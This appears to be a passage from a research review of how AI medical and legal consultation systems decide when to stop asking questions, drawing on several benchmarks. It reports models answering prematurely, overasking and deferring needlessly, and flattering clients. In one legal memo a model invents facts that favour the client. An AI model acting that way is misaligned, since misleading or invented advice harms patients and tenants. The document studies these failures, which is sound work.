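| Ask once, then answer | 1 + 6% × 50 = 4 | 1 + 6% × 100 = 7 |
| Defer | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The system should ask if the penalty for an error is 50 but defer if it is 100, even though nothing about the patient has changed. When the penalty for an error is 50, a question that carries a penalty of 1 is worth asking only if it lowers the chance of error by more than two percentage points.

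The example is simplified because it assumes a 6% chance of error whichever answer the patient gives. In practice, the chance of error depends on the answer. Suppose 90 of 100 such patients give a reassuring answer and 10 give a worrying one, and the system would be wrong about one of the 90 and five of the 10. That is still six errors if it answers all 100, but it can now answer the 90 and defer the 10. At 100 points per error, the total is 100 points for the questions, 100 for the one error and 45 for the ten deferrals, or 2.45 points per patient. Asking is now better than deferring every patient at once, which would come to 4.5 points each, because the answer shows which patients need a professional.

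In practice, both numbers are hard to get. The chance of error usually comes from a language model's own estimate, which is often poorly calibrated. The harm from deferral depends on who is available. It is small if a nurse can call back within the hour, but large if the next appointment at the law centre falls after the court's deadline.

### MediQ and the confidence check

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turned medical exam questions into interviews to test whether models stop asking questions at the right time. One model, the Expert, started with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and a multiple-choice question about the case. A second model, the Patient, had the complete record and replied with facts from it. At each turn, the Expert either asked for more information or chose an option. One set of cases came from American licensing exams, and a second set had 140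 cases on skin diseases.

Without instructions about asking questions, the models never asked any. When Li and colleagues told them they could either ask or answer, they still asked nothing in most cases, and their accuracy fell by an average of 11.3% in relative terms. On the exam cases, GPT-3.5 chose the right option 45.6% of the time with only the opening information, 42.2% when it could ask questions first, and 55.8% with the complete record.

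Li and colleagues took GPT-3.5's finished interviews, removed the repeated questions and rewrote the rest as a paragraph. Given this paragraph, the model did 2.3 points better than it had without asking any questions. Its questions had gathered helpful facts, but it used them poorly when they were scattered through a repetitive conversation. Laban and colleagues later measured this problem on a larger scale.

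Li and colleagues addressed this problem by making the decision to stop asking questions a separate step. Before each turn, the model rated its confidence that it could answer reliably, and it could answer only if the rating reached a set threshold. They tested three kinds of rating: a number from 0 to 1, a yes or no, and a five-point scale from very unconfident to very confident. The best version used the five-point scale, had the model write out its reasons first, and averaged three attempts. It raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the exam cases to about 50%, roughly halfway between its score without questions and its score with the complete record. Li and colleagues report a relative gain of 22.3% over simply letting the model ask questions, but the accuracies in their main table imply about 19%.

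Writing out its reasons helped the model ask better questions, but didn't make it better at judging when to stop. In one example, the model wrote that the patient had listed medicines but had not mentioned liver disease or allergies, and it then asked about signs of liver trouble. A higher threshold for stopping led to longer interviews and better answers, whereas giving every patient the same number of questions reduced accuracy once that number grew too large. Li and colleagues tried many thresholds and reported the best, so the gain in a new system will probably be somewhat smaller.

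These models date from 2023 and 2024, and results from newer ones show a weakness in the test. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, only the opening information from MediQ's cases and did not let it ask questions. It still chose the right option in roughly 60 to 70% of them, compared with 86 to 91% when it had the full record. A model can therefore stop asking questions far too early and still get most cases right, because it can make a good guess from the answer options and general medical knowledge.

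### Searching for a stopping rule automatically

That weakness affects an otherwise promising line of work, the automated search for better stopping rules. *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (Sviridov, Oskin and colleagues, 2026) used MediQ for such a search, starting with rules like those of Li and colleagues, written as short programs. A language model rewrote the programs, each new version ran on a batch of cases, and the search kept high-scoring programs of several different kinds as starting points for the next round. This variety keeps the search from settling too soon on small changes to one idea. The search did not require retraining the model that conducted the interviews.

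The rules found this way were more accurate than the best earlier ones on three of four models, and they used far fewer tokens. With Qwen-3.5-27B, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.6%, while the Expert's average fell from 2,100 tokens per case to 961. With Gemma-4-31B, accuracy fell slightly, from 76.4% to 75.6%, but the Expert used 104 tokens instead of 1,412. The new rules were also better on the skin cases, which were not used in the search.

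An average of 104 tokens allows very few questions. Given what Huang and colleagues found about guessing, the search may have favored asking little because questions are often unnecessary on this test, which would be a bad approach to a real consultation. Accuracy and token counts can't confirm or rule this out, since neither measures whether the model had the facts it needed.

The rules a search finds depend heavily on how they are scored. When the same team searched for triage rules, it gave extra weight to recognising emergencies, and on a set of 45 invented cases the share of emergencies recognised rose from 60% to 97%. On a second set, the best program recognised every emergency but was right in only 75.1% of cases overall, because it treated many milder complaints as urgent. A comparable score for stopping rules would have to penalise any answer given without the necessary facts, even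 a correct guess.

### Counting the missing facts

Huang and colleagues built MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems, to measure this. Most of the problems are missing k facts, where k is the smallest number certain to settle the answer. They cover mathematics, logic, gene networks and medicine, along with a guessing game that has no fixed k. Outside mathematics, the problems generally come in several versions with the same opening but different hidden answers, so a model can't do well by always guessing the most likely answer. The main score measures whether the model had gathered enough facts by the time it stopped, regardless of its answer.

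The medical problems come from 59 decision trees in textbooks and clinical guidelines. On one path through the tree for pelvic pain, the doctor establishes whether the pain is acute or chronic, then considers a pregnancy test, then considers the findings of a laparoscopy (an examination of the abdomen with a small camera), and finally reaches a recommendation. Huang and colleagues hid the last one to four facts on each path and had the model ask for them.

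Models judged fewer than 1% of logic puzzles with missing facts to be complete, but they underestimated how many facts were missing. When a puzzle lacked two facts, their guesses were too low more than four times as often as too high. GPT-5 gave the correct number for 93.5% of puzzles with one missing fact, 50% of those with two and 25.5% of those with three.

The interviews on the puzzles with three missing facts ended as follows:

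| Model | Ended without enough facts | Stopped as soon as it had enough | Kept asking after it had enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.5% | 14.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.2% | 6.8% | 79.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 59.5% | 13.5% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.5% | 4.2% | 23.3% |

Hardly any interviews stopped at the right moment. The models that gathered enough facts asked too many questions, though not by much. GPT-5 averaged 4.7 questions per puzzle and Gemini-3-Flash 2.8. Because each puzzle has only two possible answers, a model can answer correctly without enough facts. Qwen3-30B was right on 61.8% of these puzzles but had enough facts for only 27.5%.

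A model's performance in one subject is also a poor guide to its performance in another. When three facts were missing, Gemini-3.1-Pro gathered enough facts in 88.3% of problems about the stable states of gene networks, but in only 38.0% of comparable logic puzzles. To find out whether a model stops gathering facts too early in eviction cases, developers will have to test it on those cases.

Some early stopping is easy to prevent. In a further test on puzzles with three missing facts, a program rejected any answer given before the third question and told the model to ask again, but didn't restrict what it asked about. The share of puzzles in which the model had enough facts rose from 27.5% to 53.2% for Qwen3-30B and from 56.0% to 65.7% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. GPT-5-mini, which seldom stopped early, gained little. The program needed the number of missing facts, which would not be available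 in an open conversation. A checklist provides similar information by listing the items still open. Even with the minimum of three questions, nearly half of Qwen3-30B's interviews ended without enough facts, so a minimum number of questions can't replace a check on which questions the model has asked.

Access to the right guideline helped far more. On medical problems that mixed three missing facts with irrelevant topics, GPT-5-mini obtained all three facts in about a third of cases and gave the right recommendation in 55.7%. When Huang and colleagues supplied all 59 decision trees, those figures rose to about 70% and 88.4%. This is close to the best that could be expected, because the trees used the same wording as the problems. Still, it suggests that many models stop early because they lack information about what the decision depends on, which a checklist drawn from a guideline can supply.

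Without the trees, GPT-5-mini's accuracy also varied with the order of its questions. It was right in 82.0% of the cases in which it collected all three facts in the guideline's order and 61.7% of those in which it collected all three in another order. Models may depart from the guideline's order more often in harder cases, so the order may not explain the whole gap. But a patient's early answer does determine which later facts matter. If a patient first describes pelvic pain as new and then recalls having had it for a year, the system needs to check again whether it has the right facts, even if it had been ready to answer.

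### Answering too soon

Models also answer too early when people ask them ordinary health questions. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (Handler, Bedi and Shah, 2026) tested five models for premature closure, the medical term for settling on a conclusion before gathering enough information. The newest models were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the 861 questions in the main test contained no sign of danger, but doctors had judged that they needed more context. The models still gave specific guidance on 73 to 96% of these. When a question lacked context but suggested an emergency, they did so only 5 to 36% of the time.

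Models are more cautious when a message contains an obvious warning than when it leaves out important information. This is worrying for consultations, because a person who doesn't know which symptoms matter may leave out the warning sign. A patient who writes only "I've had some heartburn since yesterday" may seem low-risk unless the model asks about sweating, which could point to a heart attack.

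Handler and colleagues then added instructions to seek clarification, withhold an answer when uncertain and refer urgent cases. These lowered the overall rate of premature answers by only 4 to 8 percentage points. They did not make the models needlessly hesitant. On questions that already contained enough context, the models asked for clarification or referred the user 3.5% of the time with or without the instructions. In a separate test on exam questions with the correct option removed, models chose a wrong option on about 70% of questions without the instructions and 48% with them. One model, Grok 3, also became less accurate on the questions it could have answered.

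In one example, about a patient with recurring hand tremors, Grok 3 at first gave a detailed list of causes and interim advice. With the safety instructions, it briefly mentioned possible causes, recommended seeing a health professional and explained when to seek emergency care. Its score rose from 0.08 to 0.75 out of 1. The second reply is certainly safer, but it sends the patient to a professional when a few questions about medicines, caffeine and when the tremor occurs might have helped them, or at least helped them prepare for the appointment. Language models graded all these replies, so the exact rates are less certain than the general pattern.

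### Asking when there is nothing left to learn

Yang and Wu tested whether models would answer, ask or defer. They showed the models 50 synthetic patient cases covering 49 diseases, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its facts, making 200 versions in all. The models were not told how much was hidden. A model that chose to ask could pick one hidden fact from a list, and then had to answer or defer.

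| First action, share of 200 states | Answer | Ask | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |

At least two of the three models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. Even when the models had all the facts, they disagreed in 37 of 50 cases. Qwen still chose to ask a question in half of those 50 cases, although the record contained no further information. Gemini did so in 6% and GPT in 2%. Part of the disagreement may come from the settings, since GPT ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off and the other two used their providers' defaults.

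For Qwen alone, Yang and Wu also compared the fact the model chose with one drawn at random from the same list. Qwen gave a diagnosis in 67.6% of 105 states after the chosen fact and in 57.1% after the random one. It gave a correct diagnosis in 43.8% of states after the chosen fact and 38.1% after the random one, a difference small enough to be chance. Among the diagnoses it gave, 64.8% were right after a chosen fact and 66.7% after a random one. In the 81 states where the two facts differed, the chosen one led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times. The choice of fact seems to have affected how often Qwen gave a diagnosis more than how accurate its diagnoses were. With only one question and one random draw per state, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

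The extra options did not clearly make Qwen safer either. When it could only answer or abstain, it answered correctly in 52.5% of states and incorrectly in 16.0%. With all three actions available, it was right in 39.0% and wrong in 15.0%. It deferred in 33.5% and got stuck in 12.5%, asking for facts that did not exist. Fourteen of the 32 earlier errors became deferrals or correct answers, but 43 of the 105 earlier correct answers were lost. If abstaining and getting stuck both count as deferral, the penalties in the cost example, with an error at 100, give similar averages of 17.4 points per state with two actions and 17.6 with three.

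With complete evidence, the three-action version gave wrong diagnoses in 4% of cases instead of 18%. But half of all complete-evidence cases ended in an impossible question, so Qwen avoided many errors by never giving a diagnosis. The study can't show which model behaved best, because nobody had determined the right action for each state. It shows that switching models can greatly change how often a system answers, asks or defers.

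Asking too many questions also yields little. *MeDxAgent* is a diagnostic system in which several models work together, with another model playing the patient. *MeDxAgent* (2026) reports that in the version that always used all 20 rounds, the patient replied "I don't know" in 62.5% of them, and the final diagnosis was right in 51.6% of cases. A real patient might have given up by then, as most of the Stockholm patients did during their long computer interview.

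### Stopping rules

An unnecessary question usually does less harm than a wrong answer, at least early in the conversation. This becomes less true later, because the remaining questions reveal less and the user is more likely to leave before getting any advice. A stopping rule should therefore discourage early answers but let the chatbot stop asking once further questions are unlikely to change its answer.

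The best-supported rule is that the system may not answer until it has settled every required item. Program code should enforce this rule. In Handler and colleagues' tests, instructions reduced premature answers but many remained, and Huang and colleagues found that blocking early answers helped the models that most often stopped too soon. Setting a minimum number of questions is a cruder version of the rule. *ProbMedTOD* (2026), which describes a system for taking patient histories, includes instructions for a model to ask at least 5 questions and at most 60. A model could meet that minimum without settling the required items, for example by asking five questions about diet. No minimum should apply once a red flag appears.

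Once the required items are settled, the system still has to deal with those marked "unknown" or "declined". It can try each plausible value for a missing fact and see whether the advice changes. Huang and colleagues' definition suggests this check, although they did not test it in consultations. If a tenant can't remember whether the notice came on the 3rd or the 5th, and the landlord's deadline is too short either way, the system can answer. If the advice depends on the date, the system should ask for the envelope or a photograph of the notice before it gives up. The next section describes the completeness test used by LexPilot, a legal system.

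A model's confidence is weaker evidence that it knows enough. Li and colleagues showed that a low confidence rating is a useful reason to keep asking questions, but a high one is a poor reason to stop. AMIE's confidence rose similarly whether it got the case right or wrong. *MeDxAgent* normally stops when its confidence passes 95%. Its developers suspect that the version that stopped earliest did so because several specialist models had inflated one another's confidence.

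A 95% threshold can also be less reliable than it appears. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), the system starts with a list of equally likely diagnoses and, after each answer, deletes those that don't fit. It stops when one diagnosis exceeds 95%, when no remaining question would add information, or after five questions. Because the remaining diagnoses always stay equally likely, one can exceed 95% only when it is the last one left, with a probability of 100%. It can still be wrong, since a "yes" to a symptom deletes every diagnosis that the system's medical database doesn't link to that symptom. If a patient with heart disease also happens to have a cough, the system could delete the right diagnosis after one answer.

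Looking for contrary evidence before stopping is safer. *MedKGI* (2025) describes a system that, once its list of possible diagnoses has stayed the same for several turns, looks for a symptom that could refute the current explanation. It gives its diagnosis only if it can't find one. Without this search, the system might settle on its first guess only because it kept asking questions that confirmed it. The paper doesn't measure the effect of this rule separately, but the rule is consistent with the benefit that Marozzo and Liò found from a similar search on faulty machines.

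Every system also needs a limit on questions, and what the system does at that limit matters more than the exact number. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) requires the model to give a final diagnosis after ten turns, however little information it has gathered. This is reasonable in an exam, where every case needs a score, but in a consultation it would turn the least certain cases into guesses. The knowledge-guided system does better by abstaining if several diagnoses remain after its five questions. A consultation system that reaches its limit should also defer, and pass on the unanswered items with the rest of the record so that the doctor or lawyer can begin with them.

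## Leading a legal consultation

Unlike a patient, a tenant facing eviction has an opponent, the landlord, who may give the court a different account of the rent, the repairs and the date of the notice. The system gets only the tenant's account, so it has to ask what the landlord says as well. Item 8 of the eviction checklist already includes this question for rent.

The tenant also has to be able to prove the facts, whereas a doctor can usually take a patient's word for when the pain began. If the tenant says he paid the March rent in cash, the system should ask whether he has a receipt, because a judge may not accept his word.

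Eviction law varies by place, and the rules on who gets free legal help vary even within one American state. In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) worked out how three legal-aid programmes in Missouri would treat the same 16 housing problems. One programme's rules covered eight of them and another's covered only two, or slightly more, since the researchers later found two mistakes in their reading of the rules.

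Finally, the fact that decides a case often seems irrelevant to the client. *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a farmer whose crops were eaten by a neighbour's sheep. The farmer took one of the sheep in retaliation, the police mediated, and both sides signed a document. Days later the neighbour carried off 500 bundles of the farmer's cornstalks, and the farmer wants to sue for their value. The farmer thinks the document concerns only the earlier quarrel, but the court case may depend on whether it gave the neighbour the cornstalks. Given this story, the language model Kimi-K2.5 told the farmer that he could certainly sue and did not ask what the document said.

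The eviction checklist has similar pitfalls. A tenant may not connect the notice with a complaint they made about the heating a month earlier, but that complaint could be their best defence where the law forbids retaliation. The table shows how the system might follow up three of the tenant's answers.

| Item | What the tenant says | What the landlord may say | What the system should ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
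| 5, the notice | "It came about two weeks ago." | It arrived a month ago | The notice, the envelope, and the name of anyone who saw it arrive |
| 8, the rent | "I paid in March, in cash." | No payment arrived | A receipt, a bank withdrawal, or a message that mentions the money |
| 9, disrepair | "The heating broke, but that's another story." | The tenant never complained | Dated messages or photographs from before the notice |

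The rule for settling a disputed item therefore has to be stricter than in medicine. The record should hold the tenant's answer and the evidence for it, or the word "none" if there is no evidence.

### What people leave out

LexPilot, a benchmark that appeared in October 2026, tests how well models handle incomplete legal stories. Before building it, Zhang, Li and colleagues measured how much people leave out. They recruited 16 undergraduates, eight of them law students, and gave each one 50 Chinese civil cases. For each case, the students read the plaintiff's claims and the facts for two minutes. Then, with the text hidden, they wrote to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff and asked whether the court would support them.

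Two legal experts had marked the details that mattered most to the two main points in dispute in each case. The law students conveyed 86.6% of these key details, while the students without legal training conveyed 68.1% in messages that were almost as long. Those without legal training mentioned no key details in 79 of their 400 messages, compared with 24 of 400 for the law students.

The comparison suggests that legal training helps people choose which facts to pass on, but with only eight people in each group, one or two forgetful students could have shifted these averages. Real clients have lived through the events and don't have to memorise them in two minutes, though they may have more distractions, such as anger at the other side.

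The team then gave messages that lacked key details to three models and had another model sort the replies into four types.

| Type of reply | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the information is inadequate | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Gives general advice and explains how the missing details would change it | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gives general advice without discussing the missing details | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
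| Predicts the verdict anyway | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

The first row alone makes the models look worse than they were, because a reply of the second type can also be useful. In one published example, a worker wants unpaid wages, but it is unclear whether the employer was the boss or a foreman, and the model explains who would owe the money in each case. This works when one fact is missing and has two possible values, but four such facts would give 16 combinations, and asking is simpler. Even if these replies count as acceptable, more than half of each model's replies either predicted a verdict without the facts or ignored that they were missing.

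### Spotting the gap and asking about it

The team built the benchmark from 432 Chinese civil judgments, 12 for each of 36 kinds of dispute, from divorce to bank cards. A model turned each judgment into two conversations between a client and a lawyer. One contained all the facts, while the other had the same number of turns but left out the details needed to decide the dispute. Legal experts checked that the missing details prevented a firm conclusion.

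The models under test received fixed instructions to compare the conversation with the legal elements of that kind of dispute and check whether anything was missing. If the facts allowed a model to reason from the elements to a verdict, it had to predict the court's decision on each claim. If an element was missing, it had to name one missing point, explain why it would matter to the court, and ask one question.

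LexPilot scores three tasks separately:

- **Completeness.** The model has to tell complete conversations from incomplete ones.
- **Guidance.** The model has to ask about an incomplete conversation, and gets two attempts. It passes if at least one question concerns the point in dispute and the case facts can answer it.
- **Verdict.** The model predicts whether the court supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim. It does this from the incomplete conversation, then after asking a simulated client up to three questions, and finally from the complete conversation.

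The verdict score is 1 for perfect agreement with the court and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Predicting victory for a claim that the court dismissed lowers the score more than a small error does.

| Model | Complete conversations recognised | Incomplete ones recognised | Useful question asked | Verdict score, no questions | Verdict score, after questions | Verdict score, full facts |
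|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.3% | 83.6% | 74.2% | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.9% | 81.0% | 73.4% | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61.6% | 79.6% | 68.9% | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 48.2% | 72.2% | 67.9% | 0.348 | 0.386 | 0.469 |
| LegalOne-8B | 59.0% | 76.9% | 61.7% | 0.337 | 0.366 | 0.492 |

Claude Opus 5 was the best of the ten models at judging whether a conversation was complete, scoring 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives complete and incomplete conversations equal weight. A model that always asked for more information would score 0.33.

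Nine of the ten models leaned towards asking too much. Claude Opus 5 asked for more facts in almost four out of ten conversations that already had enough, and judged too early in about one in six that did not. Zhang, Li and colleagues consider asking too much the better way to err, since a needless question wastes a minute and a premature verdict can mislead someone about their rights. The wording of the instructions may be partly responsible, because it tells the model to ask when an element is missing, even if the claim has already failed on another element and can be answered.

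A model can be good at noticing that information is missing but worse at asking for it. LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on Chinese law, recognised incompleteness better than all five open general models in the test, but most of those five asked better questions. Models had the most trouble when the missing details concerned a sum of money, perhaps because the figures are scattered through the story, and did best when the details concerned who owns something or who is to blame.

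### What the questions were worth

Asking questions slightly improved verdict predictions for eight of the ten models. The average score across all ten rose from 0.35 to 0.39, about a quarter of the way to the 0.51 they averaged with the full facts. Even with full facts, the best model scored only 0.646, so a chatbot that promises a client victory is overconfident, however well it has interviewed them.

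In a further experiment, the team gave three models the missing facts and had them write one set of questions that would bring the facts out and another that would avoid them. Each model then predicted the verdict from the conversations. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 with the useful questions and 0.386 with the useless ones, compared with 0.431 when it asked nothing. The other two models showed the same pattern. The conversations were artificial, and the extra text may have caused some of the drop, but the result suggests that consultation systems should not be judged by how many questions they ask.

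Claude Opus 5 also scored lower when clients changed their answers. In one version of the test, the simulated client first gave a wrong or incomplete answer and corrected it in the next turn. The model's verdict score fell from 0.518 to 0.450, losing most of the benefit of asking, even though the model ended up with the right fact. When the client was only vague at first and answered properly if asked again, the score was 0.478. These results are another reason to keep the answers in a structured record outside the conversation.

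### The client's story and the court's

LexPilot's clients leave facts out, but what they say is mostly true. Real clients also get things wrong, especially what their facts mean in law. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, June 2026) is a test built around this problem.

DLawBench has 461 cases, 264 from Chinese courts and 197 from American federal courts. Legal experts recorded each fact twice, once as the client believes it and once as the court found it. In an average case, the two versions differ on about two-thirds of the facts. One model plays the client and sees only the client's version. The model under test plays the lawyer, asks questions for up to ten turns and writes a legal memo. A panel of other models then compares the conversation and the memo with the court's version.

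In one case, a factory worker named Huang had an accident and signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan on the day he left hospital. He believes the agreement is invalid because the factory pressured him. The appeal court cancelled it for a different reason, gross unfairness. When he signed, Huang didn't know that the factory had applied the day before to have the accident recognised as a work injury. Nobody had yet assessed his disability, and the sum was far below what the law provided.

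A lawyer who hears "they pressured me" has to ask for the dates of the agreement, the factory's application and the disability assessment. Olmo-3-32B-Think, one of the models tested, wrote a memo arguing that the agreement was invalid. The memo missed the order of events and gave the settlement as 40,000 yuan.

DLawBench scores several parts of a legal consultation separately. The scores below range from 0 to 1, and the legal reasoning score is the average of the two columns before it.

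| Model | Facts mentioned in the memo | Required inquiries made | Facts treated correctly | Legal issues addressed | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.837 | 0.576 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.562 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.730 | 0.355 | 0.531 | 0.348 | 0.440 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.766 | 0.360 | 0.504 | 0.331 | 0.418 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.805 | 0.386 | 0.441 | 0.257 | 0.349 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.202 | 0.095 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.076 |

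GPT-5.5 performed best of 26 models. Its memos mentioned most of the facts, but it made only 57.6% of the inquiries that the experts had listed, such as asking for a document or checking a date. The missing inquiries are often the ones that would have tested the client's story. Because clients volunteer much of that story, a model can write a memo that looks complete after a poor interview.

LegalOne-8B came last here, after doing fairly well at spotting gaps in LexPilot. Legal training did not make it a competent interviewer.

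A score of 0.562 is hard to judge because no human lawyer took the test and there are now newer models. An experienced lawyer limited to ten questions would also miss some of the points on the experts' list.

### Sycophancy towards the client's story

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with users' beliefs or tell them what they want to hear. In ordinary conversation it often appears as simple agreement, but in a legal consultation the model may accept the client's theory of the case and use its legal knowledge to support it. If the theory is wrong, the professional look of the resulting memo makes the mistake harder for a layperson to see.

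In a dispute over a bonus, for example, the client believed that the employer owed them a deputy manager's bonus but had paid an accountant's. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about the employment contract, the pay rules and the change of job. Its memo mentioned 95% of the facts, and the conversation or the case file supported every claim in it. But the model treated a figure on a pay slip as an admission that the employer owed the money. It did not first establish whether any contract or policy promised the bonus, or whether the company that employed the client later was a separate employer. It scored 0.1 for treating the facts correctly and zero for addressing the legal issues.

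Attaching the user's own words to each answer guards against invented answers, but it doesn't help here because the client did say these things. The record also has to distinguish "the client says the employer owed the bonus" from "the contract provides for the bonus".

Zhang, Shi and colleagues look for sycophancy in the gap between the facts a memo mentions and the facts it treats correctly. The scores in the table imply that roughly 30% of the facts in GPT-5.5's memos, and about 45% of those in Grok 4.1 Fast's, were not in line with the court's version. This measure is indirect, because a model could also mishandle a fact by lacking legal knowledge or making a careless mistake, and the benchmark doesn't count how often each happened.

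The experts deliberately picked clients whose position the court had at least partly rejected, so a model that sided with the client would lose points. But some real clients are right, and a system tuned only on cases like these might learn to doubt every client, which would be a serious fault in a service for tenants. Requiring the memo to preserve the undisputed facts in each case only partly guards against this.

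A lawyer tests a client's story by imagining how the other side would reply. A consultation system can do the same by asking at least one question from the other side's point of view before it settles a disputed item. It could ask a tenant who says he owes nothing, "If your landlord showed the court a list of missed payments, which months would be on it?" A similar search for contrary evidence helped Marozzo and Liò's system diagnose faulty machines. Neither legal benchmark tests whether such questions work with clients. The wording would need care, since a frightened tenant may hear the question as an accusation.

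### Clients who defer or hold back

DLawBench runs every case with four styles of client, who hold the same beliefs but present them differently:

- **Cooperative** clients are organised and answer clearly.
- **Dependent** clients are anxious, wander off the subject and ask the lawyer what to think.
- **Withdrawn** clients distrust the lawyer, give short answers and avoid sensitive questions.
- **Adversarial** clients interrupt, push back and insist on their own view.

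The models did worst with the dependent and withdrawn clients. Results with adversarial clients were much closer to those with cooperative ones. The models lost ground mainly in gathering facts, and their legal reasoning then suffered because they had fewer facts to work with. An adversarial client at least says what they think happened, while a dependent client waits for the model to lead, and the model has to ask a withdrawn one about each document.

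In one case, parents wanted to sue over an online post reporting suspected abuse of their child. The client was withdrawn, with replies averaging about 67 characters, and evaded questions about whether the photograph hid the child's face and whether the post named the child. Kimi-K2.6 made only 28.6% of the required inquiries. It then filled the gaps in the client's favour, writing in its memo that the post showed the child's face and real name and that the abuse report was false. The memo covered 81.8% of the facts but scored zero for both parts of legal reasoning.

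The model had also stopped after eight of its ten turns, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the bonus dispute. A program that checked for unsettled items would have made it use the remaining two. If the client still didn't answer, the memo should have listed the photograph and the name as unknown.

The designers use Huang's case to show how to get facts from a withdrawn client. He will say that he signed on the day he left the hospital, but he mentions the factory's application or the assessment date only if the lawyer asks specifically about those documents. This suggests that a checklist should include narrow questions about documents and dates for when an open question produces little. Similarly, Gui and colleagues found that repeated attempts in psychiatric interviews helped most with guarded patients.

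Human lawyers would probably see some of this loss too, since short answers yield fewer facts in ten turns. More troubling, people in these groups may have the most to lose from a bad interview. Shame or fear can make victims of abuse reluctant to talk, and a tenant who knows nothing about the law is unlikely to notice that the chatbot has taken the wrong route.

### Systems built for use

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Legal Assistant*, describe a system that asks for missing facts through multiple-choice questions. It works in five steps:

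1. The user asks a question and selects a location, which determines the law that applies.
2. A small language model decides whether the question lacks anything important. The team trained it on questions that GPT-4o had written from decided cases, some complete and some with key facts left out.
3. If something is missing, a second model predicts what it is, using a network of facts and legal rules taken from decided cases.
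4. A language model turns each gap into a question with several possible answers, and the user picks one.
5. The system searches a database for the relevant laws and writes a conclusion, a legal analysis and suggestions for what to do.

One hundred people compared its answers with those of GPT-4o and two commercial legal chatbots without knowing which was which. They rated its accuracy at 4.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for GPT-4o and 3.8 for the better commercial product, and 90% said they would prefer to use it. These ratings are weak evidence of whether the advice was right, because no lawyer checked it and the users may not have understood the questions. An answer that refers to someone's own circumstances can seem more accurate than a general one even when both are wrong.

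Ready-made options suit people who don't know the legal terms, but a client in a dispute may choose the one that sounds most helpful. Asking "How did the notice reach you?" before showing the options would reduce this risk. Yao and colleagues did not test this precaution, and they report no figures from public use.

Legal-aid intake is a narrower task because the system only has to find out whether an organisation is likely to take the case, not predict who would win. According to the Stanford Legal Design Lab, intake suits AI because it involves many repetitive questions and standard rules for deciding. The lab also warns that confusing questions or a curt refusal can discourage people from pursuing their rights.

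The tool Steenhuis and Westermann built for Missouri tenants was open to the public as a pilot. Tenants could find it on a legal-help website or hear about it in a recorded message while they waited on the telephone, sometimes for hours. It took about five minutes to use. Ordinary program code checked the location and the fixed legal requirements. GPT-4-turbo then received the tenant's description and the local programme's rules, and replied that the tenant probably qualified, replied that they did not, or asked a question, up to a limit of ten. Whatever the result, the tenant got a telephone number for a full interview with staff.

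At first the model gave advice, such as suggesting that the tenant work things out with the landlord. The developers corrected this by telling it that its only job was to check eligibility. That limit also reduces the risk of such a tool practising law without a licence, which, according to *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), includes drafting a court document tailored to the user's case.

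The researchers tested the first reply by combining 16 invented problems with three programmes' rules. GPT-4-turbo gave the expected response in 39 of the 48 combinations, and two of its nine apparent errors were the researchers' own. They had designed the instructions to avoid turning away people who qualify, and across eight models and 384 replies there were only 3 wrong refusals, compared with 49 wrong acceptances and 83 unnecessary questions. As in LexPilot, the models tended to ask. That is easy to defend here, because a wrong acceptance wastes a telephone call, while a wrong refusal may lead someone entitled to help to give up.

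The questions were weaker. A managing attorney from one of the programmes reviewed 11 complete conversations and judged the outcome correct in 73% of them, but found that 63% lacked a follow-up question that would have improved the interview. The model did not treat a flimsy door or lock as potentially serious. In the first-reply test, it also did not connect a support animal with disability discrimination, and it missed the hint in "I need help fighting this in court" that a trial date might already exist.

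The attorney still gave the tool the top score for satisfaction. She may have wanted the detail that a lawyer needs to take on a case, whereas the tool was meant only to connect likely clients with a person quickly. The results come from 2024 models tested on invented tenants, and the researchers published no outcomes for the real tenants who used the pilot.

Later work from the same group describes FETCH, a system that matches people with the right kind of lawyer or service. People can lose their home, custody of a child or even their liberty because of a wrong referral (Steenhuis, 2025). In a test on 419 real queries to a nonprofit referral service, FETCH used inexpensive models and placed the right category among its top two suggestions 97.37% of the time. FETCH also writes follow-up questions. In *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, Steenhuis and Harvey (2026) had expert lawyers and language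 models assess these questions. They concluded that cheap models classify problems well, but that good questions in plain language seem to need a more expensive model. A developer could therefore use a cheap model to sort cases and an expensive one for the conversation.

### How far the results carry over

The benchmark conversations are tidier than real ones. LexPilot removes only the details that decide the dispute and keeps the rest of the story, whereas most queries to the Czech advice service contained no facts about the user's situation. LexPilot also uses only judgments that state clearly what the parties disagreed about, and excludes cases with counterclaims. Many real disputes are less orderly, and many never reach a judge.

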